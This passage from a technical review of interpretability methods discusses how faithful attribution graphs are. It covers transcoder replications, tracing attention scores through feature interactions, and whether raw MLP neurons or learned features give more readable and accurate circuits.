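The first test used prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it was harder than average. The replacement model's errors also build up from layer to layer, which adds to the difficulty.

The 0.72 correlation is the most relevant figure for tracing a hidden activation, and few other methods have a comparable one. But part of the agreement is built in, because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention patterns during the ablations, which they note nearly guarantees the predicted effect on directly linked features. The correlation doesn't separate these direct effects from knock-on effects, which are the real test. It also covers only 20 prompts and ignores whether an effect was positive or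 negative.

The third test suggests keeping traces short. The two models' responses differ more as they pass through more layers, especially in size, and larger dictionaries were slightly worse at matching the direction of the response.

Ameisen and colleagues also changed groups of related features and observed the effect on the groups above them. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the features that compute the last digit of the sum but left those for its rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in that column would have given 92.

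These results support the broad structure of a graph more than its individual scores. The experiments usually changed several features at once, often set them to negative values because setting them to zero had too little effect, and generally used the layers where the intervention worked best.

### Replications and extensions

Anthropic released an open-source library for building attribution graphs, and other groups have written their own. A joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Anthropic, describes results on several smaller models. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma-2-2B activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and there was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones, even with similar numbers of parameters, but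 the difference wasn't dramatic.

The joint report also describes cases where errors block the trace, and a subtler problem with what the features represent. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. A graph may therefore trace one sum correctly without showing the general method.

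*CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B and describes them as in line with closed implementations. The replacement score was about 0.8, which means that about 80% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. This is a useful measure of coverage, but it doesn't test whether changing a feature has the predicted effect.

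*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator. When transcoders replaced all 32 MLP blocks without error correction, the images kept their overall composition and object placement, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. A trace through those transcoders is therefore more likely to be useful for layout than for fine detail.

Reading the graphs still takes a lot of work because people have to group similar features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping. Ameisen and colleagues had tried automatic clustering and found that no single method covered all their cases.

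### Tracing the attention pattern

Freezing attention sometimes leaves out an important part of the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the original kind of graph links the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

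Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trace the attention score itself. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens depends on the product of the streams at the two tokens. Writing each stream as a sum of SAE features splits the score into pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i^{\,\text{query}}\,f_j^{\,\text{key}}\,\big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

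where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. If a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3 and the bracket is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, part of the score came from features for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features at "Sally", only where they affected what the chosen heads attended to, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead. To get this effect, they had to change 3–10% of all heads, or fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention is free to change. The experiment again measured the model's output, though the traced score is a hidden quantity.

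To keep track of which head carries each link, Kamath and colleagues' extension uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders. As a result, links through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the given one. The method also explains the attention score before the softmax, not the resulting attention weight, which depends on the scores of other tokens too.

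Other researchers have studied attention without attribution graphs. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that the model writes at one token and an attention head reads at another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides attention scores among a few identified features and measures how much remains unexplained, which is worth reporting for any method of this kind.

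### The comparison with raw neurons

The early comparisons favoured learned features partly because of what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues used elements of an MLP block's output, each of which is a mixture of the block's many hidden neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used the hidden neurons themselves and found that transcoders did clearly better. However, they set every neuron below a threshold to zero, and they didn't report a graph that kept all the neurons.

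Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used the same agreement tasks as Marks and colleagues and again traced back from an output. Switching from MLP outputs to the hidden neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. Using RelP instead closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's performance.

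RelP also gives raw neurons much of the exact accounting that attribution graphs provide. Arora and colleagues apply RelP's rules for divisors, activation functions and gates, and also freeze the attention patterns. The scores then add up from layer to layer, and there are no error nodes because the neurons belong to the original model. Freezing attention still causes the problems described earlier.

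The link scores trace one hidden neuron to another, using gradient times activation in the frozen model. Blocking the signal through the MLP blocks in between isolates the direct effect. Links chosen by direct effect reproduced over 80% of the performance, while links chosen by total effect or integrated gradients did worse. This test measures which links matter to the output, so it doesn't show that the scores predict changes in the target neuron.

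Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example with neurons. Tracing the answer "Austin" gave 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that earlier work found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and changing five of the six groups altered the top prediction. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

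That is good evidence that raw neurons can be readable, but choosing fewer than a tenth of them by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is. In human ratings from 0 to 100 collected by Marks and colleagues, features in one agreement circuit averaged 62.3 and neurons 30.2, although the neurons were again mostly mixtures rather than hidden MLP neurons. Learned features also have faults. One feature in a graph about Michael Jordan responded more strongly to the word "synergy". In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

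Learned features therefore probably make a trace easier to read, but there is no good evidence that they make it more accurate. These published comparisons include no raw-neuron equivalent of the 0.72 correlation for hidden features. Running the same ablations on both, with the same hidden targets, would answer the question much better than another comparison of circuit sizes.

Until then, it makes sense to start with hidden MLP neurons and RelP, which need no extra training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. That much computation is easier to justify if the top-ranked neurons turn out to be ones that can't be interpreted.
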